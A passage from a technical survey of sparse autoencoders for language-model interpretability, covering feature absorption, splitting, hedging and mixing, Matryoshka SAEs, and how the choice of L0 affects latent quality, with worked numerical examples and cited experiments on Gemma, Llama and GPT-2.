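Chanin couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretability in this way, because they need real text and a real language model. Another experiment shows that the automated interpretability score doesn't measure whether latents have the right decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent fired on the same text as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The automated score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. With random weights and the same L0, the SAE's automated score fell to 0.694, so sparsity alone was not enough to produce the original score.

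Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. Without them, the evidence for Matryoshka comes mainly from absorption and RAVEL, and the better TPP scores at high L0 matter little. The remaining metrics still conflict over L0, because RAVEL scores are also better at a higher L0, while automated interpretability scores are often better at a lower one. The shuffled decoder result suggests that the two can conflict partly because the automated score depends only on when a latent fires, while RAVEL also depends on what the latent does to the model's activations.

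## Why does a sparsity objective distort concepts that contain one another?

Many concepts are special cases of others. Every comma is a punctuation mark, and the word "short" starts with S. If an SAE has one latent for the general concept and another for the specific one, both should fire on the special case. But the SAE can lower its L0 by including the general concept in the specific latent's direction and leaving the general latent off. This causes the feature absorption that SAEBench measures. It doesn't harm reconstruction, so the usual loss doesn't discourage it.

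### Two dictionaries for the same data

Suppose a language model represents concept A on 30% of tokens and concept B on 10%, and B never appears without A. Their directions are perpendicular and have length one, and each concept has strength 1 when present. Both of these dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly:

| Token | Share of tokens | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
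| A only | 20% | A = 1 | "A without B" = 1 |
| A and B | 10% | A = 1, B = 1 | "A and B" = 1.41 |
| Neither | 70% | none | none |
| **Average L0** | | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **Average L1** | | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The combined latent has a value of √2, or about 1.41, because its direction, (A + B)/√2, also has length one. An ordinary encoder can compute this code. The first latent's encoder direction is A − B, which gives 1 on the first kind of token and 0 on the second. The combined latent's encoder direction is √2 × B, which gives 0 on the first kind and √2 on the second.

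The absorbed dictionary is sparser on both measures, and no dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly can be sparser on either. Every token that contains A needs at least one active latent, so L0 can't be below 0.30. L1 is the length of a path from zero to the activation, with one step per active latent, so it can't be less than the straight-line distance. The absorbed dictionary's L1 equals that distance on every token. Yet its first latent, which looks like a latent for A, is inactive on a third of the tokens where A is present.

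Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that an SAE can reach this state gradually. They measure absorption with a number δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). When B is present, the general latent fires at 1 − δ, and the specific latent's direction supplies the rest of A. In the example, the average L1 is 0.40 − 0.1δ, so every step towards absorption lowers the penalty. As Shi and colleagues point out, the proof doesn't hold decoder directions at length one. If they are held at length one, the average L1 becomes 0.2 + 0.1(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which still falls steadily from 0.40 to 0.34 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

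Shi and colleagues also note that the proof covers only one family of solutions, so it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE shows absorption. The path-length argument establishes this for the two-concept example, but only with exact reconstruction and fixed strengths. Chanin and colleagues tested less tidy cases by training small SAEs on four artificial features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one fired only alongside another, absorption occurred. When the strength of the general feature varied, absorption was partial, and the general latent typically dropped from 1.00 to 0.22 instead of to zero. Absorption also appeared, more weakly, when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. A BatchTopK SAE showed absorption too, although it has no L1 penalty, because turning off a redundant latent frees a place for another.

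The recovery theorems described earlier don't rule this out, because they need examples of every combination of features, including B without A. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the best L1 dictionary must meet for any data. One condition is that no latent may fire only while another is active. Faithful latents for A and B would violate it, because B's latent would fire only while A's is active. Dorrell studies ideal codes rather than those an ordinary encoder computes, so real SAEs may not follow the conditions exactly.

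A weaker penalty doesn't remove the incentive, because both dictionaries in the example reconstruct perfectly and the absorbed one has the lower loss for any λ above zero. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different failure, in which an SAE keeps only a general direction, such as fruit, and loses the differences between apple, banana and pear. This failure does depend on the size of the penalty. If k specific concepts are active, each adding a component of strength α, the general direction alone gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). At that threshold, the loss from one latent plus the missing detail, λ + kα², equals the loss from k latents, kλ. With three concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375, and a smaller penalty preserves the detail.

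### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in SAEs trained on real language models. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word, an answer that is easy to check. Their SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google's public suite for the Gemma 2 models, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. Each probe is a simple classifier that uses one direction in the full activation.

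In one SAE for layer 3, with an L0 of 59, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It classified words with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent normally would, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

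Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less confident that the word began with S. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The drop in confidence therefore came from the latent's S component.

To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, they identified the main latent or latents for each letter, then collected words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents fired. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction overlapped somewhat with the probe's. The absorption rate is the fraction of the probe's correctly classified words that were absorbed.

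They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and Shi and colleagues reported that the highest average rates were about 0.35. Karvonen and colleagues also found more absorption at lower L0 with SAEBench, but Wang and colleagues reported the opposite trend.

The rates are probably underestimates, because the method doesn't count cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer. On the other hand, Shi and colleagues note that the rates depend on supervised probe directions rather than on the model's own units. The experiment with "short" shows that one such direction matters to the model, but it covers only one latent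 in one SAE.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but lowers precision. In sparse SAEs, the letter latents had high precision and low recall, meaning they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At a high L0, the latents had high recall but low precision. F1, which balances the two, was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. The best value also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest L0 tested. When Chanin and colleagues edited latents to make the model name a different letter, an L0 of 75–150 worked best. No SAE's latents classified letters as well as the probes did.

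### Why an absorbed latent can have a good description

Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had latents of their own. People usually interpret a latent by reading text on which it fires, and that text would still support the description "female words" because it can't include the names that the latent misses.

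The automated interpretability score is also unlikely to reveal the gap. A judge would find it only if a test passage contained "Lily" but nothing else that activates the latent. SAEBench's test uses 14 passages, ten of them random. If 1% of random passages were like that, the gap would lower the expected score by about 0.007. Even if every latent in the SAE had a gap of this size, the drop would be less than half the smallest difference that a single run can reliably detect, according to Chanin's audit of the benchmark. The latent for "Lily" would also score well, although its description wouldn't mention that it carries the general direction for female words.

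This matters most to anyone who uses a latent as a detector. Suppose an SAE has one latent that seems to represent deception and another for fake invoices. The deception latent might not activate on fake invoices even if the language model represents them as deceptive. A detector with an average recall of 95% could catch every other kind of deception but no fake invoices, and someone who tested it on varied examples might never notice. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent.

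Checking several latents helps only if the user knows which ones have absorbed the concept, which is hard to tell from the latents' descriptions. A probe trained on the full activations avoids this problem, but it needs labelled examples of the concept. Absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model produces an answer, because the relevant concept may be spread over many latents with unrelated names.

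### Splitting a general latent

Absorption leaves gaps in when a general latent fires, but a wide SAE can have no general latent at all. In the earlier example, suppose that three special cases, each on 10% of tokens, make up all the occurrences of A. A latent for A plus one for each special case would have an average L0 of 0.60. If the three specific latents each include the A direction, the average L0 is 0.30, and a latent for A would never fire. Researchers call it feature splitting when several specific latents in a wider SAE replace a general latent from a narrower one. For example, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into latents for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII characters.

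Splitting can be harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. Both are easy to identify, and a person can combine them or use them separately. Splitting is more harmful when the language model uses the general concept. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of an SAE with latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation. If the model has a single direction for punctuation, the SAE represents that direction only as a component shared by the specific latents.

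### Latents for combinations of independent concepts

A sparsity objective can also reward merging concepts when neither contains the other. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that an SAE may represent common combinations of features at the expense of rare ones. Suppose features 1 and 2 each occur on 20% of tokens, independently, so they occur together on 4%, and feature 3 occurs on 0.1%. An SAE with three latents could represent all three features exactly, with an average L1 of 0.401.

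It could instead have latents for "1 without 2", "2 without 1" and "1 and 2". The average L1 then falls to 0.377, while ignoring feature 3 adds only 0.001 to the average squared error. With λ = 0.2, the penalty falls by about 0.005, five times the added error, so the total loss is lower. This dictionary has no faithful latent for feature 1 or feature 2, and no latent at all for feature 3.

A wider SAE would have room for feature 3, but Till expected it might use much of the extra space for more combinations, such as features 1 and 2 in different proportions. Lowering λ would reduce the incentive to combine features, but it would also weaken the sparsity that separates the features. Till doubted that any value of λ would avoid both problems and suggested penalizing decoder directions that are too similar to one another. A reader of the post tried this on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction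 score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, at about the same L0.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use colored shapes to illustrate the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Nine latents, one for each combination of three colors and three shapes, have half the L0 of six latents that represent each color and shape separately, but they hide the underlying concepts just as the lookup table described earlier does.

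To test whether this happens in practice, they compared SAEs of different widths trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error, so they must have captured information the smaller SAE missed. Others increased it because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. In the comparison between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one. Some of the duplicates resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as combinations of those latents would.

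They then trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE describes each one as a sum of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

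The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so many latents share components. But this doesn't show that the Einstein latent is just a combination of these components. The remaining 45% may include something specific to Einstein, and since Einstein was a famous scientist, the latent may have absorbed the more general concepts of fame and being a scientist. Related concepts could also have similar directions in the language model itself. Leask and colleagues claim only that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models.

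### Can splitting reveal real structure?

A wider SAE can find distinctions that the language model makes but a narrower SAE had no room for. The latents that reduced the error in Leask and colleagues' experiment must have captured some real information. One commenter on Till's post argued that too much splitting is better than too little, because researchers can still trace a computation through concepts that an SAE has split into smaller pieces. This argument is reasonable for the two L latents but less convincing for absorption, where someone who traces only the obvious latent will miss part of the computation.

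Splitting alone can't show whether the model uses the finer concepts. Dorrell found that as an ideal dictionary widens, it keeps refining its categories until every direction that occurs in the data has its own latent. This happens whatever concepts the model uses, so we should expect increasingly specific latents even if the model doesn't use the finer concepts. The loss of a general latent also doesn't show that the model lacks the general concept, since dictionary learning tends to split hierarchies even when the model represents them.

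Testing how the latents affect the model's output would give better evidence. If the uppercase and lowercase L latents have different effects apart from their shared L direction, the model uses the distinction. If only the shared direction has an effect, the split more likely results from training the SAE to be sparse.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues call sparsity "only an imperfect proxy for interpretability", and they designed Matryoshka SAEs to correct these distortions. The method divides the latents into nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. For their main SAEs, the groups are the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

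loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the five group sizes. The full loss also includes the usual term for reviving dead latents. The first group has to reconstruct all the data with few latents, so it tends to learn general concepts. Later groups can add detail.

The example with A and B shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains only the latent for A, and the second group adds a latent for B. On tokens with both concepts, a faithful latent for A leaves only B unexplained in the first group, so the squared error is 1. An "A without B" latent doesn't fire on those tokens, which leaves both concepts unexplained and raises the error to 2. These tokens make up 10% of the data, so absorption adds 0.1 to the average loss. It also lowers the L1 by 0.06, but with λ = 0.2 that reduces the loss by only about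 0.012.

The nested loss can introduce its own distortion. If a single latent has to cover these tokens, its best direction is tilted 22.5 degrees from A towards B. The first group may therefore learn general latents that include part of their most common special cases.

In tests on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka latents and 55% in the BatchTopK latents, which suggests that fewer of the Matryoshka latents were combinations.

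Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance in the activations at that L0, compared with 72% for BatchTopK SAEs, and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, the two methods harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts. In a shorter training run, giving more weight to the errors of the larger groups reduced this harm to BatchTopK's level but increased absorption. The two methods had comparable automated interpretability scores even though BatchTopK had about ten times as much absorption, so the scores evidently don't capture this difference.

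The benefits of Matryoshka SAEs have limits besides those SAEBench showed for narrow SAEs and high L0. Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on a chess-playing model, where they could compare latents with known facts about the board. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other kinds there, and slightly worse at high L0.

Even so, the method is now widely used. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs combine JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss. That may be one reason McDougall and colleagues could offer both high and low L0 settings for the same layer, although their suite doesn't isolate the effect of the Matryoshka loss.

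Other researchers have tried to reduce absorption without nested groups. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that rewards consistency across different inputs. It reports less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE, which penalizes similar decoder directions much as Till suggested. The advantage held for a model with 8 billion parameters, and reconstruction was no worse. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead tries to learn which latents are general and which are their special cases, so that a reader could see the relationship directly.

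Most of these comparisons still use first letters to measure absorption. Letters are convenient because researchers know the right answer for every word, but spelling may not be typical of the concepts people want SAEs to find. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts. It also measures full absorption, where the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the missing direction, separately from the average amount that other latents contribute. The average includes the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues' original count leaves out.

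## Can an SAE be too sparse, or not sparse enough?

Feature absorption can occur in an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly. Feature mixing is a different problem, which can occur when an SAE has too few active latents to do so. Some of the features present then have no active latent, and training can reduce the error by mixing parts of them into the latents that do fire. An SAE with too many active latents can also learn mixed directions, because the limit on L0 no longer rules them out. If mixing matters in practice at both low and high L0, each SAE has a best L0, and going below it makes the latents worse.

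### Why a small budget mixes features

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and each has strength 1 when present. Half the inputs contain both features, and the other half contain only the second. An SAE with one latent and no constant offset has to reconstruct these inputs. If the latent points along the second feature, it reconstructs that feature perfectly but misses the first. This leaves a squared error of 1 on half the inputs, or 0.50 on average.

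Tilting the latent towards the first feature by an angle θ changes the error to 1 − sin 2θ on inputs with both features and sin²θ on the others. The average is

½(1 − sin 2θ + sin²θ)

which is lowest when tan 2θ = 2, at about 32 degrees. The error is then 0.11 on inputs with both features and 0.28 on the rest, for an average of 0.19. Training therefore favors a direction that matches neither feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the second and 0.53 to the first. One latent fires on every input whichever way it points, so the reconstruction error alone causes the mixing.

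With a second latent, the SAE could reconstruct everything exactly even if only one latent could fire at a time. One latent would stand for the second feature alone and the other for both features together. But no latent would then stand for the first feature. (A constant offset would also solve this example, because the second feature is always present. It would help little if these inputs were a small share of all tokens.)

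### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this kind of mixing in SAEs that are too narrow. Feature hedging, as they define it, occurs when an SAE doesn't have enough latents to represent two correlated features separately, so one latent includes parts of both. They trained SAEs with a single latent on two synthetic features. The first was present on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second appeared with and without it:

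| Relationship | Second feature's frequency when the first is present | Second feature's frequency when the first is absent | Second feature's component in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None |
| Second occurs only with first | 20% | 0% | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative |

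The constant offset in these SAEs explains the signs. The best offset contains the second feature at its average strength on inputs where the latent is off. If the average is different on inputs where the latent fires, the latent has to correct for the difference. In the last row, the offset supplies the second feature at a strength of about 0.2, but the average when the first feature is present is 0.1, so the latent subtracts about 0.1. In the first row there is no difference to correct, and the trained offset contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2.

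In the positively correlated case, a stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing. A latent tilted towards the second feature also fires when that feature occurs alone, and the penalty discourages those extra activations. The stronger penalty made no difference when the second feature occurred only with the first, because the tilt then causes no extra activations. It also didn't prevent negative mixing, which doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned both positively and negatively correlated pairs correctly.

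Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower and absorption gets worse as it gets wider, so changing the width to reduce one tends to increase the other. Matryoshka SAEs face the same tradeoff. Their inner groups work like narrow SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in them.

To look for hedging in language models, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. They also trained each original SAE for just as long without the new latents. If an old latent contained part of a feature that a new latent now represents, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part and so move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected along 64 random directions. The result was above zero at every width they tried, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and far larger at 4,096 latents or fewer.

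In this test, L0 affected hedging much less than width did, although very sparse BatchTopK SAEs seemed to have somewhat more hedging. But adding latents can mainly reveal features that had no latent of their own, so the test would largely miss mixing between features that already have latents but can't all fire at once.

### Synthetic data with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) study that second kind of mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*. They gave their SAEs a latent for every feature and varied only how many latents could fire. Their data were synthetic, so they knew the average number of features present per input, which they call the true L0.

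The smallest experiment in "Sparse but Wrong" used five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were present at once (a true L0 of 2). A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. Another SAE, started at the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each picked up a positive component of it, and when the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component. With no correlation, the latents stayed separate. The paper suggests that in a language model, a latent for French poetry could acquire a negative component of a Harry Potter feature just because the two rarely occur together.

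They also proved that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Suppose two features of strength 1 are present but only the first one's latent fires. Adding a tenth of the second feature's direction to that latent lowers the squared error from 1 to about 0.80. On inputs where the latent fires but the addition doesn't help, the error rises by at most 0.02. The change therefore lowers the average error unless inputs of the first kind are at least ten times rarer than those of the second. A smaller addition lowers the average error even when they are rarer than that, because the reduction in error shrinks in proportion to the addition, while the increase shrinks with its square.

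The proof assumes an SAE without an offset and predicts positive mixing whenever one latent fires in place of another whose feature is also present. But in the experiment, uncorrelated features stayed separate and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The trained SAEs had an offset, which probably explains the difference, as it does in the hedging experiments.

A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at three levels:

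| L0 of the SAE | Latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | All distorted, especially those for common features |
| 11 | All 50 features correct |
| 18 | Many correct, others mixtures |

The best L0 also depended on the SAE's width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the latents were purest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, the latents mixed in some of the features that had no latent of their own. The "true L0" therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as the data, and should generally be lower for a narrower SAE.

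Too low an L0 early in training can also cause lasting errors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered an SAE's L0 from 20 to 11 during training, it learned the correct features. Another SAE, whose L0 they raised from 2 to 11, still had many wrong latents at the end. They suggest that the mixed latents are a local minimum that training can't easily leave.

### Why the frontier can reject the correct dictionary

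At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE in the 50-feature experiment had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the true feature directions and limited it to the same L0. Its error was higher, at 4.88, because on average 6 of the 11 features present had no active latent, and the correct dictionary leaves those features out of the reconstruction entirely. Latents that mix correlated features can partly reconstruct the missing ones.

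Judging by the sparsity–reconstruction frontier would therefore favor the wrong dictionary. The same thing happened throughout the range below the true L0, including at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents barely resembled the true features. A new method that recovered a language model's features exactly would look worse than existing methods if it were tested at too low an L0. So good reconstruction at a given sparsity is not even necessary for a dictionary to be correct.

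Part of the gap may come from the setup of the comparison, because the trained SAE could learn an offset to cover some of the missing features, while the correct SAE had no offset. But the five-feature SAE moved away from the correct solution even though it could learn an offset, so the incentive to mix features doesn't depend on this difference.

The frontier is misleading in this way only below the true L0. At an L0 of 11 or more, the correct dictionary reconstructs the synthetic data almost perfectly, so no other dictionary can do noticeably better. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so researchers can't tell which part of a published frontier to trust.

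### A measure of how mixed the latents are

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to look for mixing without knowing the true features. For an SAE with h latents and decoder directions d₁ to d_h, they calculate the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

c = 2/(h(h − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs with i < j

The idea is that latents become more similar when they contain parts of the same features. If two latents represent perpendicular features and nothing else, their cosine similarity is 0. If each also contains a third feature, with a component of 0.3, their similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one component is 0.3 and the other is −0.3, the similarity is −0.09, and taking the absolute value stops positive and negative similarities from cancelling out. In the 50-feature experiment, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11 and rose on both sides. It was still roughly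 lowest there in a 40-dimensional space, where the features themselves had to overlap.

This measure depends on the true features being nearly perpendicular. If a language model represents related concepts with similar directions, a dictionary that reproduces those directions will have a higher c than one that doesn't. A low c also doesn't show that a dictionary is meaningful, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The measure is therefore best suited to comparing SAEs that differ only in L0.

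### Where is the best L0 for a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, over a wide range of L0. For each SAE, they calculated c and measured sparse probing accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks. In both models, c rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing accuracy peaked at about the same L0.

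The match is encouraging because sparse probing uses labelled data and c does not, but it is less exact than in the synthetic experiments. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, while the Gemma curve had a long, shallow stretch at higher L0 that contained its lowest point. Probing on Gemma peaked at the bend just before the curve's sharp rise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that such broad minima make c better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum. They also note that c tracks probing imperfectly, particularly at high L0, and recommend using it alongside other tests.

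Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200 to 250. They found that most SAEs with a recorded L0 on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, were below 100, and concluded that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. That conclusion goes well beyond their experiments, which covered a few layers of two small models. The SAEs on Neuronpedia come from many models and have different widths, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves say that the best L0 changes with width.

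Other tests on Gemma 2 2B point to lower L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues recommended an L0 of 50 to 150 based on all of SAEBench, and the best values in the first-letter experiments were mostly between 25 and 100. The first-letter experiments usually tested one latent per letter, while the probing for layer 12 used 16 latents per task. A classifier with 16 latents can combine several impure ones, so it doesn't need a single latent that matches the concept. L0 also had a limited effect on probing for layer 12, where F1 varied by less than 0.1 across the whole range, up to an L0 of about 3,000.

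Sparse latents could be mixtures of features even though automated interpretability scores are often higher at a low L0. A latent for French poetry whose direction contained a little of another feature could still fire mainly on French poetry, and so score well. The mixture matters more for steering, because amplifying the latent would also push the model's activations along the other features, possibly in combinations that never occur in real text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain disappointing steering results, though they didn't test it.

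### Too many active latents

Raising L0 removes the incentive to compensate for missing features, but it weakens the reason for using sparsity. In the earlier example with two features that never occur together, a limit of one active latent rules out the rotated dictionary, but a limit of two allows it.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, showed how much this can matter for TopK. They generated synthetic data from 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the inputs contained 3 features and half contained 20, for an average of 11.5. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents and counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent pointed in nearly the same direction:

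| k | Features recovered, cosine of at least 0.8 | Features recovered, cosine of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| 30 | 98.4% | 24.2% |
| 50 | 94.5% | 23.4% |

The fall from 98.4% to 23.4% depends on the stricter threshold, a cosine of 0.9, which allows an angle of up to 26 degrees. A cosine of 0.8 allows up to 37 degrees. At k = 50, fewer than a quarter of the features had a latent within 26 degrees, but nearly all still had one within 37, so the SAE still represented them, only less precisely.

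The data are also much more crowded than a language model's activations. With 50 active latents in 42 dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct an activation exactly from many different sets of directions, so good reconstruction is little evidence that the directions are right. Even k = 30 is 71% of the number of dimensions. The same ratio in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, would mean about 2,900 active latents, many times more than SAEs normally use.

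In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) used less crowded data, where every input contained exactly 3 of 4,096 features, in 128 dimensions. They tried values of k from 3 to 125 and described TopK's recovery as on par with their own method's, which found nearly every feature. So having more active latents than features is not always so harmful.

The success at k = 20 fits the proof in *Sparse but Wrong*. The incentive to mix features exists whenever some inputs contain more features than the SAE has active latents, even if the average input doesn't. With TopK, k therefore has to be at least the largest number of features in any input, which is 20 here. However, Chen and colleagues didn't test k below 20, so they didn't show how quickly recovery declines when k is too small.

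### Latents that disappear after a paraphrase

A latent that represents a meaning should usually still fire when someone expresses the same meaning in different words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this with TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it, and called this its sensitivity. They trained SAEs at every combination of three widths, from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and three values of k. For rare latents, which they defined as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the averages were:

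| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Changing the width altered sensitivity by only about 0.02. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell. At the largest width, raising k from 32 to 128 cut the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing k by reconstruction would therefore have led a researcher to the SAEs whose rare latents were least stable.

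Near ties may explain this. Suppose a TopK encoder scores five latents at 5.0, 3.2, 1.10, 1.09 and 0.4. With k = 3, the third latent is selected by a margin of 0.01. If a paraphrase lowers its score to 1.08, the fourth latent replaces it, although the third's score fell by only 0.02. With k = 2, the cutoff lies between 3.2 and 1.10, so the same change doesn't affect which latents are selected. Scores tend to be closer together further down the ranking, so a larger k puts the cutoff where near ties are more common. A latent can also drop out if its score falls to zero or below, because the encoder applies a ReLU after choosing the top k.

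Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how far each active latent was above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. In pairs of one latent that dropped out and one that survived, the one that dropped out was closer to the cutoff about 73% of the time, and between 75% and 85% of the time in six other layers. Latents that fired on at least half of all activations were much more stable, with sensitivity of 0.956 or more even as width and k rose together.

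Part of the decline may come from including more weak activations in the average. Suppose a latent fires strongly on ten texts and still fires when eight of them are paraphrased. With a larger k, it also fires weakly on ten more texts, and still fires when three of those are paraphrased. Its sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.55, even though it is just as reliable on the original ten. Someone who ignored weak activations might then lose nothing by using the larger k. The averages don't show how much of the decline comes from this and how much from changes in the dictionary.

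The definition of "rare" could also distort the comparison. A higher k makes the average latent fire more often, so the range from 0.5% to 5% may contain a different kind of latent at each k. But a narrower SAE also has a higher average firing rate, and width had almost no effect on sensitivity, so this distortion is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some latents should drop out when a text is paraphrased, such as a latent for the word "big" when the paraphrase uses "large". Stability also depends on the training objective, not just on k. When they added a training term that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase, the sensitivity of rare latents rose by 8.83 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

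### Do these results conflict?

Huang and colleagues found that latents became less stable as k rose from 32 to 128. That whole range is below the L0 of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results. The two studies used different models and training methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Their measures also differ, since paraphrase sensitivity concerns when a latent fires and decoder similarity concerns the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

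Both results could hold for the same SAE. Raising L0 could remove unrelated features from a latent's direction while adding weak activations that disappear after a small change in wording. The cleaner direction would probably matter more for steering, but the unstable activations could be a serious problem for a detector that has to work on any phrasing, unless its user counts only strong activations. Neither study measured both properties in the same SAEs, so we don't know how often this tradeoff occurs.

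The synthetic TopK results don't conflict with the case for a higher L0 either, because they come from SAEs whose budget of active latents was well above the number of features present. Lamsiyah and colleagues read them as evidence that recovery depends on how a method allocates its active latents, not as a ranking of methods for language models. The results do show that L0 can't rise indefinitely without harm, and the mixed latents at an L0 of 18 in the 50-feature experiment support the same conclusion.

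It is less clear that a language model has a single correct L0. In synthetic data, each feature is either present or absent, so the average number present is well defined. In real activations, features may vary in strength down to almost nothing, and the count depends on how strong a feature must be to count as present. The best L0 may also differ between latents. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined how strongly activations projected onto the decoder directions. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. They suspect the L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0, which fits this explanation.

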